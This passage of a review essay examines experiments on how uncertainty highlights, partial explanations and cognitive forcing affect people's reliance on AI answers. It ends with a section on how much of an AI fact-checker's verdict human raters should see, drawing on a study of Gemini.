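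The clearest success for highlighting comes from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), in which people judged which of two SUVs had more cargo space relative to its length. In a first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool without highlighting. On four easy comparisons, both groups were right more than 90% of the time. On the fifth, the AI tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Search engine users were right 93% of the time on that comparison, compared with 47% for AI users. Nobody who received a wrong answer from the AI queried it again.

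In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an AI tool built on GPT-3, which gave the researchers access to token probabilities. The tool coloured only the measurements in its answers. Numbers with a probability of 50% or less were red, and for one group the other numbers were green. The first two comparisons were easy, and the third was likely to produce an error:

| Highlighting | Correct on the third comparison |
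|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

Both kinds of highlighting were significantly better than none, mainly because they got people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who began by asking the AI for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 with highlights asked a useful follow-up question on the third comparison, compared with 2 of the 19 without. On the second comparison, where the first answer was usually right, only 5 of 24 people with highlights asked one, so they were checking more when they had reason to.

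However, the researchers designed the experiment so that the highlights would be informative. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third comparison. The model was therefore likely to be both wrong and unsure on that query, and a second query would usually return the right number. Highlighting only numbers also avoids much of the problem that correct words can look improbable because they have synonyms. So the experiment shows that people respond to informative highlights when they can check the answer easily, but it doesn't show that token probabilities usually produce such highlights.

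The study also provides little evidence about underreliance, because the easy comparisons produced few false alarms. Each question had only two options, so guessing would have been right about half the time. People with highlights did about that well on the third comparison, while the AI's error led most people without highlights to choose the wrong car.

### Marks based on probability and on predicted edits

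In ordinary text, the highlights are less likely to fall on the errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlighting with AI-written code. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected three faulty programs, with up to ten minutes per program. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on low-probability tokens, and one had highlights on tokens that other programmers had tended to change when correcting the same program. The researchers randomised which program had which highlights.

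| | No highlights | Low probability | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with predicted edits than with probability highlights. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.066). The time limit probably hid part of the difference. Programmers also added significantly less code with predicted edits than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, although on all three programs the most tests passed with predicted edits and the fewest with probability highlights.

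The researchers also tested whether highlighting changed what programmers did by comparing how often they edited the same tokens with and without it. Programmers changed 65% of the predicted-edit tokens when those were highlighted and 47% when they weren't. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 26% and 23%, so programmers seem to have largely ignored the probability highlights. One said there were so many that they were "noise", and another noticed that they were on code the AI had got right.

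A poor signal may therefore do little harm if users quickly recognise it as poor. Programmers can do this by running the code and seeing whether a marked line causes a problem. However, every program was faulty, so the experiment can't show whether highlights would make programmers distrust code that works.

### Words, steps or the whole answer

Villavicencio and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether highlighting helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. They gave 192 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, half of which were wrong. Most participants had a university degree, all had used language models before, and none worked in medicine. Participants could open links in the answers or search Google in a panel beside the answers.

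The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. One showed the answer with no sign of uncertainty. Another added a red bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third presented the answer as a diagram, with a central claim connected to arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last coloured individual words in shades of red, and users could hover over a word to see its exact score or move a slider to mark more or fewer words.

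The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted. The last two columns, calculated from those shares, give d′ (how well people told right answers from wrong ones) and c (which way they leaned, where a negative value means towards accepting).

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
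| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 1.02 | −0.69 |

Total accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. Word highlights raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, the only significant change in agreement. People accepted more of both the right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

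No display significantly changed how strongly acceptance depended on whether the AI was right, so the small rise in d′ is weak evidence that word highlights helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. A second set of estimates in the same paper puts acceptance of wrong answers at 47.2% without highlights and 58.3% with them. On those figures, d′ is about 1 in both groups, and the highlights only made people more willing to accept the AI's answers.

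Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the warning made people agree more with the AI because highlighting individual words reassured them about the rest of the answer. If a long answer has only a few dark red words, a reader may conclude that the model's confidence is high everywhere else. Some participants did take the colour as a warning, and one wanted to double-check whenever there were many red words. Others found the highlights distracting or hard to read around.

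The diagram of reasoning steps affected checking more than agreement. People who saw it opened a link on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They seem to have treated the diagram partly as a substitute for outside evidence, much as participants in Warren and colleagues' study did with written explanations.

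But they still checked the AI's wrong answers more often than its right ones, searching the web for 33.9% of the questions it got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. People who saw word highlights, or no sign of uncertainty, did not search significantly more often when the AI was wrong. So the steps apparently gave people some idea of which answers to doubt, even though their final answers were no more accurate.

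People's confidence in their own final answers also fell, from an average of 4.25 out of 5 with no display of uncertainty to 4.09 with the overall score and 3.96 with the steps. People who saw word highlights agreed with the AI more often, and their confidence averaged 4.16, not significantly lower than with no display.

The three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the step and whole-answer scores were numbers the model gave when asked. One display was a bar, one a diagram and one coloured text, and only the coloured text had a slider. Any of these differences could have caused the results, so we can't conclude that marking words is worse than marking steps just because it is more detailed.

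Villavicencio and colleagues defend the design because, they argue, each level of detail calls for its own method in practice, and a single format would have put some displays at a disadvantage. The experiment is therefore a reasonable comparison of three possible products, but a weaker test of the effect of the level of detail alone. A stricter test could average the same token probabilities over words, steps and whole answers, and colour the text the same way each time.

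### Can the user check the marked part?

Even a well-placed highlight only shows people where to look. In the car experiment, participants could get the right number by asking the AI again. The medical questions were much harder to check. One participant reported checking carefully through web searches and feeling very confident, but answered only half the questions correctly.

Participants without highlights already checked answers often, so highlights had less to add. They opened links on more than half the questions, compared with about a quarter in Kim and colleagues' "Theta" experiment. Many said they knew AI answers could be wrong. Their main obstacle was probably understanding the evidence they found.

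One programmer had a related complaint, that a highlight didn't show whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the whole line. Others wanted to know the reason for the AI's uncertainty. When Vasconcelos and colleagues showed the programmers a design with one score for the whole program, most disliked it because it helped them even less in finding the fault. They also preferred shading to exact percentages, which they found distracting.

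Li and Aral tested highlights that people had almost no way to check. In their experiment on Google's AI answers, 817 people saw highlighted text with the links removed, and 814 saw the same answers in plain text. The researchers added the colours by hand, based on web searches rather than the model's probabilities. Green meant that a search had found similar content, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant.

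Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.179. People also spent less time on the highlighted answers. Participants weren't asked to find errors, so the loss of trust could have been sensible doubt about the claims highlighted in orange or needless doubt about the whole answer.

Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high or low certainty, but their figures suggest that the orange marks are responsible. Each highlighted answer had either both orange and green marks or orange alone, and trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone. If people saw the two versions about equally often, they trusted answers with both colours almost as much as plain ones, and nearly all the loss came from the orange-only version. No group saw green alone, so the experiment can't show how green affects trust by itself.

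Professional translators are much better placed to judge a marked word, because they know both languages and have the original text beside the translation. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professionals corrected machine translations of social media posts and medical abstracts from English into Italian or Dutch. One group saw no highlights. The others saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, on a separate program trained to find errors, or on passages that at least two of three other translators had changed.

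The researchers planted 13 serious errors in the translations, for example by reversing a number or adding a "not". Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these than translators without them. The uncertainty highlights marked all 13. But a model is likely to assign a low probability to a word it would not have written, so errors inserted by hand are easier to detect this way than a model's own confident mistakes.

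On ordinary text, the uncertainty highlights were much less precise. Translators working without highlights changed only 11% of the text the highlights would have marked in Italian, and 22% in Dutch. The highlights covered 37% of the text those translators changed in Italian and 31% in Dutch, compared with a little under 20% for random highlighting.

None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. About two thirds of the translators worked more slowly with highlights than without them on medical abstracts, but the same proportion worked faster with them on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues think this is because the two kinds of text contain different errors. A doubtful medical term may require a long search, while an awkward phrase in a post is quick to fix.

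Most translators said the highlights hadn't influenced their edits or helped them find errors they would have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Even highlights based on other translators' edits were unpopular. People may notice false alarms more readily than they notice a cue's help, since they can't know which errors they would have missed without it.

### Is unmarked text read as safe?

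In Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment, people overlooked more errors when the software failed to underline them. The same could happen with a language model, and would be more dangerous because the errors that highlighting misses are often the ones the model is most confident about. If users assume that unhighlighted text has been verified, they will be least careful with those errors.

The code experiment does not clearly support this worry, because it compares different sets of tokens. Programmers left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens alone when they had predicted-edit highlights, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when they had no highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues report this difference as significant. The second figure includes the faulty tokens that the highlights would have marked, and programmers often changed those even without highlights.

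A fairer comparison uses the same tokens with and without highlights. The published averages imply that the predicted-edit highlights covered about 23% of the tokens. Without highlights, programmers left 53.5% of those tokens unchanged, so they must have left about 87% of the other tokens unchanged to reach the overall 79.3%. With highlights, they left almost the same share of the other tokens unchanged, 87.1%. The calculation is rough because slightly different numbers of people worked on each program, but there is no sign in it that the programmers neglected unmarked code.

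In the base 7 program, the predicted edits marked an unwanted "0" but not a second fault that the tests didn't catch. Three of the nine programmers with these highlights fixed only the first fault, compared with three of ten who had probability highlights and two of eleven who had none. The three with predicted edits submitted their incomplete fix after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes for those with probability highlights and 7.5 for those with none. They may have stopped looking once they had dealt with the highlight, but there were too few people to establish that.

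The translation data allow a better comparison, because Sarti and colleagues looked at the same passages with and without colour. The table uses the highlights based on other translators' edits. The figures for unmarked text follow from the ratios that the researchers report:

| | Marked text edited | Unmarked text edited |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, highlights visible | 26% | 6% |
| Dutch, highlights hidden | 28% | 11% |
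| Italian, highlights visible | 37% | 8% |
| Italian, highlights hidden | 18% | 3% |

The Dutch results look like the feared effect. Translators who saw the highlights edited the marked text about as much as those who didn't, but they edited the unmarked text only about half as much. Edits to unmarked text fell similarly with the other two kinds of highlighting. In Italian, however, translators who saw highlights edited both the marked and unmarked text more. The marks seem to have made them suspicious of the whole translation.

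Each kind of highlighting had only three translators per language, so personal habits could account for much of this. If the three Dutch translators without highlights happened to be heavy editors, the others would seem to edit too little by comparison. Sarti and colleagues think that cultural differences may also matter. Not every edit is a correction, so some of the changes that the Dutch translators didn't make may have been unnecessary. Some translators said that after noticing errors the highlights had missed, they ignored the colours and checked every sentence. Experience with faulty highlights may therefore protect people from relying on them too much, if they can recognise the errors the highlights miss.

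Colour can also reassure people directly when it marks support instead of doubt. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, students accepted more of the wrong answers when coloured phrases linked the answers to facts in the question. Signal detection measures showed that the students leaned more towards accepting answers (c moved from −0.11 to −0.45) and became somewhat worse at telling right ones from wrong ones (d′ fell from 1.39 to 1.14). Nguyen and colleagues also cite Ramírez and colleagues (2019), who found that good highlights saved people time when classifying text but poor ones made them less accurate.

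Using green for high confidence comes close to this kind of reassurance. Spatharioti and colleagues found no harm from adding green to red, but the error in their experiment was usually highlighted in red. A wrong number in green is a harder case, because a user might trust it more than the same number in plain text.

To test whether highlighting some errors makes people miss others, an experiment could give people answers with several errors and highlight a random selection of them. Researchers could then compare how often people miss the unmarked errors with how often they miss the same errors in plain text. The experiment should also highlight some correct words to measure how often people reject something true. A designer could combine these rates with the precision and recall of a real uncertainty signal to estimate whether highlighting would prevent more mistakes than it causes.

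## What happens when part of the explanation is left out?

Many users ignore links and highlights. Cognitive forcing is harder to ignore because it makes them think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who might otherwise settle on the first diagnosis that fits. A partial explanation applies this idea by leaving out a step in the AI's reasoning. Users have to work out the missing step themselves to see whether the conclusion follows, and the hope is that they will notice an error on the way.

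### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to AI-assisted decisions. Their designs showed people the full explanation but changed when they saw it. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options.

A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates saved and similarity of flavour. It chose the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrates, so people could catch the error by comparing its list with the photograph.

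Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove. The last row can be calculated from the first two because the AI was right on three quarters of the questions.

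| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong. But people still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Total accuracy hardly changed, possibly because people seem to have made slightly fewer correct choices when the AI was right (last row). That five-point difference is a rough estimate and could be due to chance.

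The reduction in overreliance also depends on what counts as following the AI. When the researchers scored both choices together, people followed the AI's wrong suggestion 30% of the time with immediate explanations and 26% with forcing, not a significant difference. None of the three forcing designs did significantly better than the others.

### Who benefits, and who minds?

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs a little less, though those differences weren't significant on their own. People did worst on the AI's errors with the designs they trusted and preferred, which is a clearer sign of a trade-off.

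Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing may have reduced overreliance by making the task harder. In their cost-benefit account, an explanation is more worth using when the alternative takes a lot of work. But people rated the task about equally difficult with forcing (2.84) and without it (2.86), so there is little support for this suggestion in the ratings.

Buçinca and colleagues also split the participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They conclude that people who scored high benefited more. But the two halves made similar gains in choosing which ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong. Forcing raised correct choices from 8% to 29% in the high-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the low-scoring half. The gains differed more when both choices had to be correct, with a rise from 2% to 11% in the high half and from 3% to 6% in the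 low half. Only the rise in the high half was significant, but the researchers tested each half separately, so this doesn't show that forcing helped one half more than the other.

Oddly, the forcing bothered the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their liking for the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while neither rating fell significantly in the other half. Perhaps the people who enjoyed thinking would have thought about the meals anyway and found the extra steps a nuisance.

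### Leaving out steps

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen, Tag and van Berkel removed part of the explanation. Their shortest-path study had 264 participants and used weighted graphs, which are networks whose links each have a length. Their spelling and grammar study had 210 participants.

Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The abstract gives no rates for either study. It also doesn't report whether partial explanations increased underreliance by leading people to reject more correct suggestions, or how they affected total accuracy compared with either baseline.

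Even so, the order of the three results matters for the theory. A partial explanation gives people some of the reasons and also leaves a gap for them to fill, so an advantage over no explanation could come from either. Comparing it with the full explanation is a better test of the gap, and there the partial explanation did worse. The simplest reading is that partial explanations helped because of the steps they kept.

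This may not hold for every kind of explanation. A path through a graph and a corrected spelling are fairly easy to check, so a full explanation is very useful. When nobody can check the answer, as with a prediction about whether a student will pass a course, a full explanation can just make the answer more persuasive. Leaving part of it out might then help by making the answer less persuasive.

People also have to be able to work out the missing part themselves. Looking back on these experiments in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, De Jong (2026) reports that participants engaged with completing the explanation when they felt able to reason independently, and otherwise relied on the AI. If so, leaving out a step helps least on the problems people find hardest, where they most need a warning. In the experiments, people with a high need for cognition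 also benefited more from the AI's explanations.

### What the missing step can hide

An invented graph shows what can go wrong. There are two routes from the start to the finish, one through A and one through B. On the map, the links on the first route have lengths 2 and 6, and those on the second have lengths 4 and 3. The route through B is therefore shorter, at 7 against 8. Here are the full explanations for a right suggestion and a wrong one:

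| | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: length through A | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Step 2: length through B | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Conclusion | Go through B | Go through A |

The wrong suggestion comes from misreading a 6 as a 4. With the full explanation, a user can compare each number with the map and find the mistake.

If the interface leaves out step 1, it hides the mistake, and everything still on the screen except the conclusion is true. Users who measure the route through A will get 8 and reject the suggestion, but those who don't will see a correct sum and a confident conclusion. If the interface leaves out step 2 instead, the false 4 stays visible, and the user has to work out only the part that the AI got right.

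When the suggestion is right, leaving out step 1 can instead lead users to reject it. They know that the route through B has length 7 but not that the other route is longer, so they have to fill in the missing step from the map. Someone who misreads the map, or who notices only that the first link to A is half as long as the first link to B, may reject an answer that the full explanation would have confirmed.

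A little algebra shows when a gap should help with wrong answers. Suppose each wrong answer contains one false step. Let v be the chance that a user notices it when it is visible, g the chance that a user works it out correctly when it is missing, and h the chance that the missing part includes it. A full explanation then exposes a share v of the errors, and a partial one exposes:

share of errors caught = (1 − h) × v + h × g

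People catch more errors with the partial explanation only if they are more likely to work out a missing step correctly (g) than to notice a visible false one (v). Suppose they notice half of the visible false steps, work out 30% of the missing steps correctly, and the missing step is the false one 40% of the time. They then catch 42% of errors with the partial explanation and 50% with the full one.

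The main hope behind cognitive forcing is that a gap will make people read the remaining steps more carefully. This calculation leaves out that effect, which would raise v for the partial explanation and could reverse the result. De Jong and colleagues' finding suggests that any such benefit was too small to make up for the missing information, at least in their two tasks.

In practice, designers have to leave out part of the explanation without knowing which step is false. Knowing this would help them choose where to put the gap, but a system that could identify the false step could correct it.

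### Fewer errors accepted, fewer decisions correct

Even a gap that works as intended can cost more than it saves. Take again the invented user who accepted 90% of both right and wrong answers from an AI that was right 80 times in 100, and so made 74 correct decisions. Suppose that partial explanations lower acceptance to 80% for right answers and 60% for wrong ones:

| | Before | With partial explanations |
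|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 72 |

The user now accepts 12 errors instead of 18, a drop of a third, and is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d′ rising from 0 to about 0.59. Total accuracy still falls by two points, because the user rejects six more wrong answers but also eight more right ones.

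With these rates, partial explanations would raise total accuracy if the AI were right less than 75% of the time and lower it if the AI were right more often. The rates are made up, but the meal experiment allows a similar estimate. Forcing raised correct choices by 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered them by about five points when it was right. If those differences stayed the same, forcing would begin to reduce total accuracy once the AI was right about 79% of the time. That figure is at best a rough guide because the estimate of the loss is so uncertain, but many current systems are right much more often than that on everyday questions.

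### The path that stops at a wall

Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments included a condition with incomplete explanations, which sounds like the same idea as partial explanations. In this condition, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a barrier, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023).

A correct path never meets a barrier, so it would run all the way to the exit, while a wrong path would stop partway through the maze, exactly where the AI made its mistake. A user who saw the path stop short would therefore know where the error was. The equivalent in the graph would be to cut off the wrong explanation at the false 4 and show the right explanation in full.

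An incomplete path makes checking easier, while the gaps in a partial explanation make it harder, so people's responses to an incomplete path can't show whether gaps make them reason. The maze design also depends on knowing where the walls are. The researchers had built the mazes and could mark the point of failure, but software that could find that point could normally choose a different route.

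### Newer tests of cognitive forcing

Recent experiments have used other ways of making people think first, with weaker results than those from the meal task. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time, so it represents a good modern system better than an AI that is wrong a quarter or half of the time.

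In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict either along with the photographs or only if they pressed a key. When they had to press the key, they did so for about 27% of the pairs. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two arrangements. If people had to ask for the verdict, they did slightly but significantly worse when the AI was right, and somewhat but not significantly better when it was wrong.

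The second experiment came closest to testing a partial explanation. All 77 participants saw the AI's verdict, but its similarity score for the two faces was sometimes visible and sometimes hidden until they pressed a key. Hiding the score didn't significantly change participants' accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. They asked for the score in 12% of cases when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, so they had some sense of which verdicts to doubt.

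When the AI was right, people who asked for the score did worse than people who saw it automatically. Kokje and colleagues think that people asked when they were already sceptical, and that the score didn't change their minds. That would be a problem for any design that lets users reveal the missing part of an explanation, because those who do may be looking for a reason to disagree with the AI.

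In the third experiment, 86 people gave their own answer and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them. They could then change their answer. The researchers compared this with showing the verdict from the start. The shares in the table follow from the rates they report for all decisions:

| | Verdict shown from the start | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI when it was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
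| Final answer matched the AI when it was wrong | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| Total accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in total accuracy was not significant. However, people agreed with the AI significantly more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, which is contrary to what is usually expected of cognitive forcing.

Most of the agreement with wrong verdicts came from people who had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its output. They accounted for about a quarter of the cases in which the AI was wrong. Because they already agreed with the AI, nothing prompted them to reconsider. A user who fills a gap in an explanation with the AI's mistake would be in the same position.

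Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. That fits the first experiment reasonably well. It fits the third only if we count just the verdicts that people saw, because underreliance fell when counted over all the pairs. People rejected about 41% of the right verdicts they saw, but everyone who saw one had already chosen the opposite answer, so we would expect a high rate of rejection.

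### Asking people to supply the reason

A gap in an explanation encourages users to think, but they can ignore it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) made the thinking compulsory. The 214 participants reviewed AI help with five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. For each task, the AI produced a plan listing its steps, then a draft. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

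One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI must have assumed when it chose that step. This exercise resembles a partial explanation because the plan shows the step without the reason for it, which the user has to supply. A second group had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group clicked a button to continue.

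The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and the group that imagined changes missed the most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues describe the assumptions exercise as the most effective at reducing overreliance. It did rank first, but these comparisons don't show that it worked better than a button. Underreliance didn't differ significantly between the groups.

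A further analysis, which adjusts for the task and for differences between participants, conflicts with the unadjusted figures and makes the result harder to interpret. It links the assumptions exercise to lower odds of accurate feedback than in the control group (an odds ratio of 0.45), although that group was the most accurate in the unadjusted figures. People also appear more accurate on the plans with errors, where the unadjusted figures show them less accurate. Both reversals would make sense if the adjusted analysis had counted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones. In that case, the assumptions exercise did beat the control, but the paper doesn't say that the answers were counted this way.

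Participants considered the exercise about imagined changes more helpful, even though the people who did it missed the most errors.

Forcing can also fail when decisions have serious consequences. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of the risk of violence. The failure was greatest among people with a low need for cognition. It is much harder to check whether a patient will become violent than to compare a list of ingredients with a photograph, so thinking more may not have helped people reach a better answer.

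### A step left out and a fact the AI never had

An explanation can also be incomplete because the AI lacks information. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking a drug, while the AI has only last month's prescription. The AI could then explain every step of its reasoning and still leave out the most important fact.

The two kinds of gap need different responses from the user. When a designer has removed a step, the system still has it, so the interface can mark the gap, prompt the user to fill it in and then show the original for comparison. When the AI never had the fact, the interface can't mark the gap or show what is missing, so the user has to notice that an argument that looks finished is incomplete.

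*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) examines this second problem. Participants predicted whether candidates should be hired, and sometimes had relevant knowledge that the AI lacked. The researchers set up the task so that the AI was more accurate than people without this knowledge and less accurate than people with it. Seeing the AI's reasoning made participants trust it more and rely less on what only they knew. They had answered before seeing the AI's answer, as in one of the forcing designs from the meal experiment, but this did not fully protect them.

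*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) argues that telling users what an explanation leaves out is impractical, because any explanation omits so much that a full list would overwhelm them. Letting users explore the model themselves gives them more information but doesn't guarantee that they will understand it.

A deliberate gap is much easier to label, and it probably needs a label. *Critical or Compliant?* found that readers often miss omissions, and someone who doesn't notice a gap won't try to fill it. Other readers may notice the gap, take it for sloppy reasoning and reject a right answer. A note such as "work out the length of the other route before you decide" would deal with both problems. It would also show users that the system has the missing step, so they don't mistake the exercise for a limit of the AI's knowledge.

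### Will people keep filling the gaps?

Most experiments on cognitive forcing last a single session, but a user who fills in a missing step on the first day may stop doing so by the hundredth. De Jong compares this to computer security warnings, which people learn to dismiss without reading, and expects that users could learn to respond to a prompt without thinking.

Partial explanations also take longer to use, and professionals who must make many decisions a day have little time to spare on each one. Their employers can switch to a competing product that gives the whole answer at once. An expert may also find it tedious to fill in a gap that a beginner would learn from.

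The best argument for partial explanations could be that they give people practice. People who work out some steps themselves might keep skills that they would lose by reading finished answers. De Jong points out that the evidence for this is missing, because researchers have mostly measured accuracy and reliance right after people used the system. Professionals could also come to depend on the tool, reasoning only when it leaves a gap and stopping once it no longer does.

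## How much of the AI's own verdict should a human checker see?

A partial explanation keeps the AI's conclusion and leaves out a step that leads to it. An interface can also do the reverse and show the evidence without the conclusion. AI safety researchers are interested in this option because developers rely on people to judge what AI systems produce. Developers often train chatbots by having people rate a model's answers, then adjusting the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. If raters approve false statements that sound right, the model learns to make more of them. People also review AI systems' behaviour in tests and after release to catch harmful actions.

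As the output gets longer and harder to check, raters need help, and an AI assistant is an obvious way to provide it. But if raters copy the assistant's verdict, its mistakes end up in the training data. The developer needs raters who are right in at least some of the cases where the assistant is wrong.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

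The researchers trained a version of Gemini to check the sentences. It split each one into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers without AI help were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the workers' vote on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

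This arrangement can't correct the AI's confident errors. The reported figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them on sentences that no human reviewed, so even perfect raters could have raised total accuracy only to about 93.5%.

### Nine kinds of help

Jain and colleagues then tested whether AI help would make people more accurate on the low-confidence sentences, even though the AI was worse at these than they were. They could show or hide each part of the AI's work. For a sentence about vitamin C in strawberries, the parts looked like this:

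| Part | What the rater saw |
|---|---|
| Search results | The AI's search queries, with links and short extracts from the pages it found |
| Evidence | Selected quotes, such as one giving 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g and another saying adults need 40 mg a day |
| Reasoning | The separate claims in the sentence, and what the quotes implied about each |
| Verdict | Accurate |
| Confidence | High (95%) |

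The ten groups averaged 72 people each. One had no help, one saw only search results, and one saw search results and evidence. Six saw different combinations of reasoning, verdict and confidence, and any group that saw the reasoning also saw the evidence. The last group saw a "debate", with one full set of reasoning for the sentence being accurate and another for it being inaccurate.

The table shows the share of correct individual ratings on the 280 sentences. Jain and colleagues report some of these figures directly, and those marked "about" are estimates from their other results. The last two columns give d′ (discrimination) and c (lean). For both, a rating that matches the AI's verdict counts as acceptance, even in groups that didn't see the verdict.

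| Help shown | AI right | AI wrong | All | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Search results | about 72% | about 64% | 68.7% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Verdict and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 1.0 | −0.6 |
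| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Debate | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% | 0.7 | −0.1 |

People who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. They caught fewer than half of its errors, while people with no help caught 61.5%. The drop in errors caught was statistically significant for all three displays in the table that combined a verdict with reasoning or confidence. Most of the change was in how strongly people tended to agree with the AI.

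Showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict made them significantly more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues point out that the AI can find good quotes and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who sees only the quotes can still reach the right conclusion, which is likely one reason for the result. Si and colleagues found a similar effect with Wikipedia paragraphs shown without a verdict.

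This advantage is not very well supported. Showing evidence was the only one of the nine kinds of help that significantly improved accuracy over all 280 sentences (p = 0.023), and that result would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. People shown evidence also weren't significantly more accurate than people in most of the other assisted groups. The experiment found no overreliance with evidence alone, but it was too small to rule out a drop in accuracy of a few points when the AI was wrong.

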